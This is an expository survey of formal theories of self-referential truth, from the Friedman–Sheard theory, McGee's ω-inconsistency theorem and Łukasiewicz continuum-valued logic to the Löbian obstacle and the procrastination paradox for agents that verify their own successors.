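| Either A or "not A" is true | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| If every instance of a generalisation is true, so is the generalisation | all nine |
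| If "for some x, A(x)" is true, so is some instance | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Rule: from A, infer that A is true (Necessitation) | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Rule: from "A is true", infer A | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Rule: from "not A", infer that A is not true | 4, 5, 8 |
| Rule: from "A is not true", infer "not A" | 1, 4, 6, 7, 9 |

No set contains both Factivity and Necessitation, because together they produce the knower paradox. KF is not among the sets, because the base theory makes "λ or not λ" true and KF does not.

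Sets 1 and 4 each contain eight of the twelve principles, but set 1 is useless because it makes every sentence true. If the liar sentence λ were not true, then λ would hold, and by the first principle it would be true. So λ is true. But then "not λ" holds, so by the same principle "not λ" is true as well. Since the truths now include a contradiction, T applies to every sentence. Set 4 is the largest combination that avoids this result.

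Scharp (2020) reads the classification more pessimistically in *Conceptual engineering for truth*. Scharp treats the twelve principles as platitudes that define the concept of truth, argues that only small subsets of them are consistent, and concludes that there is no property of being true. But eight out of twelve is not obviously small, and FS keeps the rules that correspond to the two halves of the T-schema.

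Using a weaker logic helps only a little. Leigh and Rathjen repeated the classification in intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law that every sentence or its negation holds, and again found nine maximal sets. Only two of the original twelve principles fit into more sets than before. The one about "some" became compatible with every set, and "if A, then A is true" became compatible with set 7.

### Guessing and revising

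We can prove that FS is consistent by using a construction from the revision theory of truth, which Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta introduced in 1982. Like Kripke's construction, it proceeds in stages, but it leaves no gaps. We begin with a guess about which sentences T applies to, such as that it applies to none. Given this guess, classical logic makes every sentence either true or false. The sentences that come out true become the new extension of T, and we evaluate every sentence again.

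| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | true | true | true | true |
| T("1+1=2") | false | true | true | true |
| The liar λ | true | false | true | false |
| The truth-teller τ | false | false | false | false |

At stage 0, T applies to nothing, so "λ is not true" holds. T therefore applies to λ at stage 1, which makes λ false. At stage 2 λ is true again, and its value continues to change at every stage. The truth-teller keeps whatever value the first guess gave it.

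From stage 1 onwards, T applies to exactly the sentences that were true one stage earlier. Classical truth obeys Tarski's clauses, so all the axioms of FS are true at these stages, whatever the first guess was. If A is true from stage k onwards, then T("A") is true from stage k+1 onwards, so each use of Necessitation raises the starting stage by at most one. The converse rule does not raise it, because if T("A") is true from stage k onwards, A is already true from stage k−1 onwards. In a proof that uses Necessitation n times, every line is therefore true from stage n+1 onwards.

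No contradiction is true at any stage, so FS is consistent. Every arithmetical theorem of FS that doesn't contain T is also true, because every stage uses the standard natural numbers and such a sentence has the same truth value at all of them.

However, the argument treats one proof at a time, and longer proofs may need later stages. No finite stage makes all the theorems true together. We can continue to stage ω by letting T apply to the sentences that have remained true from some finite stage onwards. But neither λ nor "not λ" has settled, so T applies to neither of them, and the axiom for "not" fails. The axiom holds again at stage ω+1. *Revision Revisited* (Horsten, Leigh and colleagues, 2012) follows the process through all the transfinite stages. It calls a sentence *stably true* if it is true from some stage onwards, and *nearly stably true* if any later exceptions stop within finitely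 many steps after a stage like ω. All theorems of FS are nearly stably true, but the axiom for "not" is not stably true.

### McGee's theorem

Vann McGee proved in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) that no interpretation of T makes all the theorems of FS true of the standard numbers. The proof uses a sentence σ and an endless list that starts with it. Let s₀ be σ, s₁ be "s₀ is true", s₂ be "s₁ is true", and so on. The code of sₙ can be computed from n, so the diagonal lemma supplies a σ equivalent to "for some n, sₙ is not true". The proof in FS then goes as follows.

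1. σ ↔ for some n, sₙ is not true, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Suppose not σ. Then sₙ is true for every n, by line 1.
3. For every n, the sentence "sₙ is true" is true, because it is the next item on the list and line 2 covers every item.
4. "For every n, sₙ is true" is true, from line 3 by the axiom for "every".
5. "Not σ" is true. By line 1 it is provably equivalent to the sentence in line 4, and Necessitation makes that equivalence true.
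6. σ is true, by line 2, because σ is s₀.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict the axiom for "not". So the supposition in line 2 is wrong, and σ holds.
8. σ is true, by Necessitation from line 7. By Necessitation again, "σ is true" is true, and so on through the list.

FS proves that some sₙ is not true (lines 1 and 7). It also proves that s₀ is true, that s₁ is true, that s₂ is true, and so on for every n (line 8). FS is therefore ω-inconsistent.

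The revision process shows how a consistent theory can prove all this. It starts from the guess that nothing is true, and the list then develops as follows.

| Stage | Items that T applies to | First item that is not true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | s₀ |
| 1 | s₀ | s₁ |
| 2 | s₀, s₁ | s₂ |
| 3 | s₀, s₁, s₂ | s₃ |
| ω | all of them | none, so σ is false |

At every finite stage, σ is true because the list contains an exception, but the exception moves one place further along the list each time. Any finite collection of theorems holds at some stage where the exception lies beyond every item that appears in those theorems. After all the finite stages, no exception remains.

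The proof doesn't need all of FS. Halbach and Rossi list its assumptions as Necessitation, a little arithmetic, and three principles about T. If T applies to both "if A, then B" and A, it also applies to B. T never applies to both A and "not A". If T applies to every instance of a generalisation, it also applies to the generalisation. Set 5 of the Friedman–Sheard classification satisfies these conditions too, so it is also ω-inconsistent, even though it drops the principle that either A or "not A" is true.

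The theorem does not assume factivity, so we can also read T as "I believe". It then applies to an agent whose theory of itself includes the principles that its beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, and that it believes a generalisation whenever it believes every instance. If the agent also believes everything this theory proves, the theory is ω-inconsistent, even if it does not include the principle that the agent's beliefs are correct.

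### What the quantifier axiom contributes

Only line 4 of the proof uses the axiom for "every". Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, show that FS without this axiom has a standard model. They run the revision process through the finite stages and collect the sentences that remain true from some stage onwards. The collection is consistent because any finite number of its members are true together at some stage. They then extend it to a maximal consistent set by deciding each unsettled sentence, such as λ, one way or the other, and let T apply to the sentences in that set.

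A maximal consistent set contains exactly one of A and "not A", and it contains "A or B" exactly when it contains A or B. So T obeys the axioms for the connectives. But T violates the axiom for "some", because the set contains σ and every sₙ. T therefore applies to "for some n, sₙ is not true" but to none of its instances, "s₀ is not true", "s₁ is not true" and so on. Since T applies to every sₙ, σ is false in this model.

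Cieśliński and colleagues prove that dropping the quantifier axiom altogether leaves a theory that proves no more arithmetic than its base theory. Over PA, it therefore cannot prove that everything provable in PA is true, since that would imply that PA is consistent. But the model satisfies the quantifier axiom for sentences of plain arithmetic, because among these, T applies to exactly the true ones. An agent could keep the axiom for those sentences, and so keep Tarski's proof that PA is reliable. The ω-inconsistency comes from generalising over infinitely many sentences that themselves contain T.

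### Yablo's list and Visser's hierarchy

McGee's σ belongs to the list it describes. Stephen Yablo found a paradox in which no sentence refers to itself, only to later ones:

- S₁: for every k > 1, Sₖ is not true.
- S₂: for every k > 2, Sₖ is not true.
- S₃: for every k > 3, Sₖ is not true.

The list is infinite. Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then no later sentence is true, so Sₙ₊₁ is not true. But no sentence after Sₙ₊₁ is true either, which makes Sₙ₊₁ true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence on the list is true. But then no sentence after S₁ is true, so S₁ is true, which is again a contradiction.

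The last two steps generalise over the whole list, so they need the single statement "for every n, Sₙ is true if and only if Sₙ". If we have only the separate T-sentences, one for each Sₙ, we can still prove that S₁ is not true, that S₂ is not true, and so on. Because S₁ fails, we can also prove that some later sentence is true. The result is ω-inconsistent. It is still consistent, because a proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, and we can satisfy those by letting T apply to just one Yablo sentence that is at least as far along the list as every sentence they mention. As with σ, the exception to "Sₙ is not true" can always lie further along the list.

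Yablo's paradox may not be entirely free of self-reference. Halbach and Rossi formalise the list of sentences with a version of the diagonal lemma that produces one formula S(x) for all of them, and this formula refers to itself. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (Leach-Krouse, 2011) describes the list as the result of "unfurling" a self-referential sentence into a sequence. Replacing "true" by "provable" supports this view. Gödel's sentence, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable", is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent. Leach-Krouse shows that each sentence in the unfurled version, "for every k > n, Sₖ is not provable", is equivalent to the same statement.

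Albert Visser's hierarchy without a bottom gives each sentence on Yablo's list its own truth predicate. Each predicate Tₙ has T-sentences only for sentences whose truth predicates all have numbers higher than n. The theory is consistent, because a proof uses finitely many T-sentences and so only finitely many of the predicates, and the one with the highest number can serve as the bottom of an ordinary Tarski hierarchy. But the whole theory has no standard model. Let Sₙ amount to "for every k > n, Sₖ is not trueₖ", where "trueₖ" expresses Tₖ. A finite sentence cannot contain infinitely many predicates, so Sₙ uses Tₙ₊₁ to describe what holds of the later ones. In a standard model every n is an ordinary number, so the T-sentences cover every sentence on the list, and Yablo's argument leads to a contradiction. To keep the standard model, the levels therefore need a bottom as well as a restriction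 of each truth predicate to other levels. The procrastination theorem, a result about agents that rely on their successors, depends on a similar endless deferral.

### Does ω-inconsistency matter?

The case for FS rests on the desirable properties it keeps. In *The Deflationist's Axioms for Truth*, Halbach and Horsten (2005) argue that a theory of truth should be simple and compositional, prove many generalisations, use classical logic, and prove exactly those sentences that it proves true. They say that KF "scores miserably" on the last requirement, which FS satisfies because of the two rules. FS's logic is classical throughout, and the revision argument shows that it proves no false arithmetic. If T were only a tool for reaching conclusions about numbers, it would not matter much that T has no interpretation over the standard numbers.

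Horsten and colleagues point out that one can consistently add to FS the statement "every sentence of plain arithmetic that is provable in FS is true". The resulting theory proves more arithmetic, and one can repeat the step. But the same statement about all sentences is inconsistent with FS. Arithmetic can prove that FS proves every sₙ, because each proof consists of proving σ and then applying Necessitation n times. If everything provable in FS were true, every sₙ would therefore be true, but FS proves that some sₙ is not.

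So FS, like KF, proves that some of its own theorems are untrue. In KF, the liar sentence is an example. FS does not identify an example, and it proves that each theorem on the list is true. An agent that used FS as its theory of truth would be convinced that at least one of its conclusions was wrong, even though it could prove each candidate true.

As with KF, one can still consistently add the soundness schema, "if A is provable in FS, then A", for each sentence A separately. If FS proves A, the instance adds nothing. If it does not, "A is not provable in FS" is a truth of arithmetic, and the instance follows from it. The revision argument shows that FS is consistent with all the truths of arithmetic. But the step from the separate instances to a general statement of trust fails.

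Leon Horsten, who co-wrote the 2005 defence, and his colleagues conclude that this makes FS "rather unattractive as a truth theory". They prefer a weaker theory, PosFS, whose theorems are all stably true. PosFS keeps both rules, the axiom for "and", and the principle that A and "not A" are never both true. It gives up the principle that one of the two must be true, and the inference from the truth of every instance to the truth of the generalisation. One can consistently add "everything provable in PosFS is true", but PosFS on its own proves no more arithmetic than PA. Cieśliński and colleagues are harsher, calling ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency" in a countably additive theory of probability modelled on FS.

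How serious the defect is depends partly on the logic. Second-order arithmetic can quantify over sets of numbers, and its axioms have only the standard numbers as a model, so an ω-inconsistent theory in that setting has no model. Anyone who thinks that we grasp the standard numbers, and are not just following first-order axioms, therefore has reason to think FS could not be true.

In *Development Processes*, Gorbow (2025) defends a way of accepting FS without non-standard numbers. On this view, the set of truths is a single object that changes as revision proceeds, much as the sums 4, 4 − 4/3, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 and so on can be seen as one rational number that develops towards π. A condition counts as satisfied if the process can reach a stage from which the condition always holds. Every theorem of FS meets this standard, but there need not be a final stage where they all hold together, just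 as no sum in the series equals π.

This explains what someone might mean by asserting the theorems of FS, but it changes the meaning of "some". Normally, if some item on a list is untrue, one could find that particular item and correct it. Here "some sₙ is not true" holds at every finite stage because of a different n each time, and each sₙ in turn becomes true and stays true at all later finite stages. So an agent that took the statement as a warning about its own beliefs would have nothing to correct.

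## Truth in degrees: Łukasiewicz logic

FS keeps classical logic and gives up the T-schema. One can instead keep T("A") ↔ A for every sentence A and change the logic so that sentences have degrees of truth, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The liar then gets the value 1/2. Jan Łukasiewicz, who developed this logic, began with three values. Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, traces Łukasiewicz's motive to the idea that some statements about the future are not yet true or false. A theory of truth needs his later version, which uses every real number from 0 to 1.

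### Connectives on the interval from 0 to 1

Let v(A) be the value of A. The values of complex sentences are as follows.

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − v(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of v(A) and v(B) |
| A or B | the larger of v(A) and v(B) |
| A ⊗ B ("strong" and) | v(A) + v(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| A ⊕ B ("strong" or) | v(A) + v(B), or 1 if that is more than 1 |
| If A, then B | 1 − v(A) + v(B), or 1 if that is more than 1 |
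| For every x, A(x) | the infimum of the values of the instances (the greatest number that none of them falls below) |
| For some x, A(x) | the supremum (the least number that none of them exceeds) |

When every value is 0 or 1, these rules agree with classical logic, and the strong and weak connectives coincide. For values in between, strong conjunction adds together the amounts by which the values fall short of 1. If A and B each have value 0.9, the weak conjunction "A and B" has value 0.9, but the strong conjunction A ⊗ B has value 0.8.

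"If A, then B" has value 1 exactly when v(A) is no greater than v(B), so "A if and only if B" has value 1 exactly when the two values are equal. The T-schema therefore requires v(T("A")) = v(A) for every A.

For the liar, this gives v(λ) = 1 − v(λ), so v(λ) = 1/2. A strengthened liar μ is equivalent to the negation of T("μ") ⊕ T("μ"). This strong disjunction is completely true once μ is at least half true, so μ amounts to "this sentence is not even half true". If the only values were 0, 1/2 and 1, μ would have no consistent value, because assigning it 0 would make it 1, and assigning it 1/2 or 1 would make it 0. If every value from 0 to 1 is allowed, v(μ) = 1 − 2v(μ), so v(μ) = 1/3. With n copies of T("μ") instead of two, the solution is 1/(n+1), which is missing from the scale 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. So no finite scale of evenly spaced values is enough for all these sentences.

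Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", also has value 1/2 if "Santa Claus exists" has value 0. The usual proof that Santa Claus exists relies on *contraction*, the step from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B". When v(A) = 1/2 and v(B) = 0, the premise has value 1 and the conclusion only 1/2, so Łukasiewicz logic rejects the step. As a result, one cannot freely use the same assumption twice in a proof. The argument of the knower paradox also fails, because it uses the supposition B("κ") twice to refute it. An agent that reasons in this logic can have both Factivity and Necessitation for its truth predicate.

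### Degrees of truth are not probabilities

The contradiction "λ and not λ" has value 1/2, because both of its parts do, whereas any probability assignment would give it probability 0. Similarly, "λ or not λ" has value 1/2 but would have probability 1. Unlike probabilities, degrees of truth are compositional, so if A and B both have value 1/2, "A and B" must have value 1/2 too.

An agent that gives probability 1/2 to heads expects the coin to land one way or the other, but there is no corresponding fact to discover about the liar. Degrees of truth suit vague words such as "small", because one box can be small to a greater degree than another, but it is less clear what they mean for the liar. Hartry Field, whose book *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008) examines this theory at length, suggests that it may be vague which values are high enough to count as truth. Smith finds this suggestion unexplained.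 He adds that Łukasiewicz's original motive gives little reason to add further values, since "not yet settled" is the absence of a truth value and does not obviously come in degrees.

### Why every finite set of sentences has a solution

A solution to each of the equations above is a fixed point, a number that a function maps to itself. A continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself always has a fixed point, because its graph has no gaps and must meet the diagonal somewhere. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that the same is true of every continuous function that turns n numbers in this interval into n numbers in this interval.

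Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, asked whether one could add such a truth predicate to ordinary arithmetic. Clemens (2008), in *Minutes*, of a University of Connecticut logic group, sets out how they used Brouwer's theorem:

1. Choose finitely many sentences A₁, ..., Aₙ for which the T-schema should hold, and take the standard numbers as the domain.
2. Guess values x₁, ..., xₙ for T("A₁"), ..., T("Aₙ"), and let T have value 0 for everything else.
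3. Work out the values of A₁, ..., Aₙ under this guess. They depend continuously on x₁, ..., xₙ.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some guess returns exactly the values it started with. The T-schema then holds for all n sentences.

Step 3 works even for sentences with quantifiers. If the guesses change by at most some small amount, the value of a formula with k occurrences of T changes by at most k times that amount. This bound is the same for all instances of a generalisation, so it also applies to the infimum and supremum of their values.

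A proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, so the axioms used in any one proof all hold in some standard model. The whole theory is therefore consistent, and its theorems about plain arithmetic are true. The argument resembles the consistency proof for FS and likewise leaves open the possibility that no standard model satisfies all the theorems together.

The T-schema also limits what the language can express. Suppose the language had a connective Z such that Z(A) has value 1 if v(A) is exactly 0, and value 0 otherwise. A sentence ζ equivalent to Z(T("ζ")) would have no possible value, since 0 leads to 1 and every other value leads to 0. All the connectives must therefore be continuous, which rules out any test for exactly 0 or exactly 1. One can only approximate such a test, for example with the negation of A ⊕ A ⊕ ... ⊕ A, with n copies, which has value 1 when v(A) is 0 and falls to 0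 by the time v(A) reaches 1/n. An agent can thus say that a sentence is close to completely false, but cannot sharply separate complete falsehood from everything else. The probabilistic reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues has a similar limitation because it uses open intervals.

### Restall's theorem

Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved two results about combining this logic with Peano arithmetic. The first is that arithmetic stays classical, meaning that every sentence of plain arithmetic has value 0 or 1, so only sentences that contain T can take intermediate values.

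The theory does not remove the Löbian obstacle for an agent that relies on proofs. "A is provable" is a sentence of plain arithmetic, so it is either completely true or completely false, and a proof can use it as an assumption any number of times. The only assumptions that the proof of Löb's theorem uses more than once are of this kind, so the proof still works.

Restall's second result is that the theory with the T-schema is ω-inconsistent. McGee's sentence σ, which caused the trouble in FS, is harmless here. Every item on its list has the same value as σ, so v(σ) = 1 − v(σ) and all of them get 1/2. The sentences on Yablo's list can all have value 1/2 too. Restall's list uses strong conjunction to make small shortfalls grow:

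- a₀ is equivalent to "not every one of a₁, a₂, a₃, ... is true".
- a₁ is a₀ ⊗ a₀, a₂ is a₁ ⊗ a₀, and in general aₙ₊₁ is aₙ ⊗ a₀.

So aₙ contains n strong conjunctions and n+1 copies of a₀. Over the standard numbers, v(a₀) must be 1 minus the infimum of v(a₁), v(a₂) and so on.

*Suppose v(a₀) = 1.* Strong conjunction with a completely true sentence doesn't change a sentence's value, so every aₙ has value 1. The infimum is then 1, so v(a₀) = 0.

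Suppose v(a₀) = 1 − d, where d is greater than 0. Each copy of a₀ subtracts d, so v(aₙ) is 1 − (n+1)d, or 0 once that becomes negative. However small d is, the value reaches 0 after finitely many steps, so the infimum is 0, which makes v(a₀) equal to 1.

Neither case is possible, so the theory has no standard model. In a non-standard model with real truth values, the second case still fails, because the values reach 0 at some ordinary n. Therefore v(a₀) = 1, and a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on all have value 1. But a₀ is the claim that not all the items are true, so the exception must have a non-standard number. This makes the theory ω-inconsistent.

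The problem arises because a quantifier over infinitely many sentences can turn continuous functions into a discontinuous one. Each v(aₙ) varies continuously with v(a₀), but their infimum is 1 if v(a₀) is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. "Every aₙ is true" is therefore a test for whether a₀ is exactly true, and a₀ is the strengthened liar that uses this test. With only finitely many T-sentences the test is incomplete, which is why Brouwer's theorem can still supply a solution.

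### The quantifier rule behind the result

Restall reasoned about truth values. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, found a proof within the theory that shows more precisely which principles are responsible. Let β be equivalent to "some Cₙ is true", where C₀ is "if β, then 0=1", C₁ is "if β, then C₀", and so on.

1. If β, then for some n, Cₙ is true. This follows from the choice of β.
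2. For some n, if β, then Cₙ is true.
3. For some n, Cₙ₊₁ is true, because "if β, then Cₙ" is the sentence Cₙ₊₁.
4. β, because line 3 implies that some Cₙ is true.

Once the theory has proved β, it could derive 0=1 from any Cₙ by applying the rule "from A and 'if A, then B', infer B" n+1 times. It therefore rejects each Cₙ while proving that one of them is true. In Łukasiewicz logic, Cₙ is equivalent to the negation of β ⊗ β ⊗ ... ⊗ β, with n+1 copies of β, so β is almost the same sentence as a₀.

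Bacon identifies the questionable step as line 2, which moves a quantifier out of a conditional, from "if A, then some x is F" to "for some x, if A, then x is F". Suppose A has value 1/2 and the values of "n is F" approach 1/2 from below without reaching it. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, the values of "if A, then n is F" then approach 1, so the conclusion has value 1, like the premise. This depends on the conditional being continuous.

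Bacon describes two weaker logics that lack the rule. One allows truth values that are not comparable with each other. The other keeps all values comparable but gives up the inference from "not not A" to A. In Bacon's example of the second logic, "if A, then B" has value 1 if v(A) is at most v(B), and value v(B) otherwise. The value of "if A, then 0=1" is therefore 1 when v(A) is exactly 0 and jumps to 0 when v(A) is any higher, so this example could not accommodate the T-schema. Bacon's examples show that neither logic implies the quantifier rule, but Bacon left open whether either logic can combine the T-schema with a standard model.

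### Truths about truth in general

The T-schema guarantees compositionality one sentence at a time. For any particular A and B, T("A ⊗ B") has the same value as T("A") ⊗ T("B"), and T("not A") has the same value as not T("A"). This does not mean the theory can state these principles for all sentences at once. Hájek and colleagues proved that adding the general principles makes the theory inconsistent if induction also applies to formulas containing T. According to *Set Theory and Arithmetic in Fuzzy Logic* (Běhounek and Haniková, 2015), Hájek and colleagues' consistency proof for the theory without these principles allows this extended induction, so the general principles cause the contradiction.

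Restall's list shows why. The theory proves a₀, and so proves that a₀ is true. The general principle for ⊗ implies that if aₙ is true, then so is aₙ₊₁, because strong conjunction with a completely true sentence does not lower the value. By induction, every aₙ is true, but a₀ means that not every aₙ is true. Without the general principle, the theory can prove each step but not that all the steps hold, so it cannot carry out the induction.

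The same list rules out the statement "everything provable in this theory is true", much as McGee's list does in FS. Each aₙ is provable because it is a strong conjunction of theorems, but the theory proves that not every aₙ is true. Accepting the whole T-schema therefore does not give an agent general trust in its own reasoning.

### Can one live with ω-inconsistency?

In *Truth without Standard Models*, Barrio and Da Re reject both this theory and FS, arguing that in every model of either theory, "true" applies to objects that are not codes of sentences. They were replying to Shunsuke Yatabe, who considers this a secondary problem and connects ω-inconsistency with *co-induction*. A co-inductive definition has no starting case and describes an infinite object by how it unfolds. For example, it can describe an infinite list of numbers as a first number followed by another infinite list. Computer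 scientists use such definitions for processes that never end, and Yatabe argues that rejecting ω-inconsistent theories of truth would mean rejecting a useful tool.

Barrio and Da Re answer with a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is true, it is true that it is true, and so on for ever". It has the co-inductive structure that Yatabe describes, but it can consistently have any truth value and does not exclude the standard numbers, so endless unfolding alone does not cause ω-inconsistency. The inconsistency in Restall's list also depends on the shortfall accumulating.

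Field thought highly of the theory's treatment of conditionals but abandoned it because of Restall's result. In a passage that Smith quotes, Field refers to the "clear inadequacy of the continuum-valued semantics for languages with quantifiers". For languages without quantifiers, Field proved that one can add a truth predicate that satisfies the T-schema for all sentences together, while every sentence without "true" keeps its classical value. This is possible because a sentence without quantifiers depends on the truth values of only finitely many others, so the discontinuity never arises.

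Smith is unimpressed, because logicians usually reject a solution to the liar that fails for the strengthened liar, and this theory fails for paradoxes stated with "every" or "some". The objection is especially strong for an agent that wants to trust its later conclusions, because that trust is a claim about all of them. Field later developed a more complicated conditional, and *Revisionism Revisited* (Field 2025) improves this approach further and includes a version with a continuum of values.

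### Infinitesimal truth values

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, and a co-author argue in *Infinitesimally False* that Field gave up too soon. They propose adding more truth values by using the hyperreal numbers, which include *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. If a₀ falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, then no ordinary number of strong conjunctions can bring the value down to 0.

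The usual rule for quantifiers no longer works, because infinite sets of hyperreals need not have an infimum. For example, every positive infinitesimal ε lies below all of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. But so does 2ε, which is larger, so these numbers have no greatest lower bound. Demski and a co-author therefore let quantifiers range only up to a *hyperfinite* number H, which is larger than every ordinary number but has the same first-order properties as a finite one. "For every" then takes the minimum of the values up to H, and this minimum always exists.

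Let v(a₀) = 1 − ε. Since aₙ contains n+1 copies of a₀, its value is 1 − (n+1)ε, and the lowest value is 1 − (H+1)ε. The definition of a₀ requires

1 − ε = 1 − (1 − (H+1)ε) = (H+1)ε,

so ε = 1/(H+2). The essay gives 1/(H+1), which would be correct if aₙ contained n copies of a₀. The difference does not affect the argument. The same equation also has a solution if H is an ordinary number, which makes the pattern easier to see.

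| Last number in the range | v(a₀) | v(a₁) | Value of the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Hyperfinite H | 1 − 1/(H+2) | 1 − 2/(H+2) | 1/(H+2) |

In the last row, every aₙ with an ordinary n is infinitesimally close to completely true, but "every aₙ is true" is infinitesimally close to completely false. If we ignore infinitesimal differences, this is the ω-inconsistent pattern that Restall found. The proposal gives a₀ a consistent value by letting the quantifiers range over non-standard numbers as well, so it does not bring back the standard model.

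Demski is interested in the problem partly because of interpretability, the study of what an AI system is representing or thinking about. A thorough account of this may need a theory of meaning, and Tarski's theorem suggests that no such theory can apply to itself. If so, people might be able to interpret only systems that are less capable than they are in this respect. A theory of truth that covers its own language might let people interpret systems as capable as themselves, though the essay does not claim that this proposal is the right one for this purpose.

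Demski and his co-author also doubt whether they have escaped Tarski's hierarchy. Peano arithmetic has no largest number, but their quantifiers range only up to H, so addition may be defined only for numbers up to H. Their arithmetic would then be weaker than the one they set out to extend. They suggest they may have found an endless series of theories with ever larger ranges, each able to express truth only for the smaller ones. In that case, an interpreter would again need a stronger theory than the system it was interpreting.

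## Agents that act only on proof: the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox

An agent can do without a truth predicate by acting on what it has proved, since arithmetic can define provability without paradox. The difficulties return when such an agent builds a successor, because it must rely on proofs it has not seen. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, written by Fallenstein and Soares at MIRI, presents the standard model of this situation.

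### A suggester and a verifier

Most formal models of intelligent agents place the agent outside its environment and assume that its later versions will choose well. Fallenstein and Soares follow Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in treating the agent as part of the environment. Its later versions are then part of the environment too, and the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well. This applies even if the agent leaves its own code unchanged, because that also counts as choosing a successor.

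In the model, the agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of that choice, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent need not be able to calculate this number, but it has a definition of it and can prove things about it. It has two components and a default:

- The *fallback policy* f gives a default action f(o), such as doing nothing.
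- The *suggester* is a clever program that the designers do not fully trust. It proposes an action a, together with a formal proof in some theory S that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
- The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent does a. Otherwise it does f(o).

If the theorems of S are true, this agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback policy. Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback because it is unlikely to destroy the world, even though it won't solve the world's problems.

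Fallenstein and Soares consider formal proof a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and think a self-improving AI would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. They do not expect a real AI to reason about the physical world by formal proof.

### The argument for a successor of the same kind

Suppose action a rewrites the agent into another suggester–verifier agent with its own theory S′, fallback policy f′ and expected utility EU′. Let g(o′) be the action this successor will take after observing o′. The original agent needs to prove that a is at least as good as f(o), and it starts from two assumptions about the environment. First, the expected utility of a is the average of EU′(o′, g(o′)) over the possible next observations, plus a term for the chance that outside interference stops the successor from running as designed. Second,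 this total would be at least EU(o, f(o)) if the successor always took its fallback action. The agent can then reason in S as follows.

1. For every o′, either S′ proves that g(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), or g(o′) is f′(o′). The successor's code guarantees this.
2. If S′ proves that g(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), then it is.
3. For every o′, g(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), from lines 1 and 2.
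4. Action a is at least as good as f(o), from line 3 and the two assumptions.

Only line 2 needs the soundness schema for S′. The other lines require the agent just to read a program and compare averages. The designers used the same argument when they built the first agent, since they believed that the theorems of S were true. We would like the agent to be able to justify its successor in the same way.

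### How Löb's theorem blocks it

The obvious choice is for the successor to keep the same theory, so that S′ is S. Line 2 then requires S to prove instances of its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, S can prove such an instance only if it already proves the statement that the instance is about. So S would have to prove, without examining any particular action, that every possible action is at least as good as f′(o′), which would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy. If S contains the whole schema, it is inconsistent, and the agent can approve any action.

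Suppose instead that both agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. Then the agent cannot use line 2, so it cannot use this argument to approve a successor, even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to remain one. Such a machine cannot verify a successor that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that a rewrite would do strictly better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. With an inconsistent theory, the machine might approve any policy, including by luck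 the best one.

The problem can also arise without rewriting. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it cannot conclude A until it has checked the assistant's proof line by line. The same can happen without an assistant, because there may be a short proof that A is provable even though every proof of A is astronomically long.

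Letting "A is provable" license whatever A licenses would repair both of these cases, but Weaver shows that other cases remain. Suppose the machine proves "A or A is provable". Each half would license the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either half separately. Or suppose it needs "for every n, A(n)" and has proved only that each instance A(n) is provable. It cannot always infer the first from the second. For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in S". S can prove that every instance is provable, because if n doesn't code such a proof, a computation shows this, and if it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But the general statement is the consistency of S, which S does not prove.

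### The button

Löb's theorem depends on details of formal proof, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle is not just an artefact of the model. Their example, the procrastination paradox, needs no formal logic. An agent's goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each moment the agent can press the button or do nothing, in which case an identical agent will face the same choice a moment later. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it can wait. Every later agent reasons in the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

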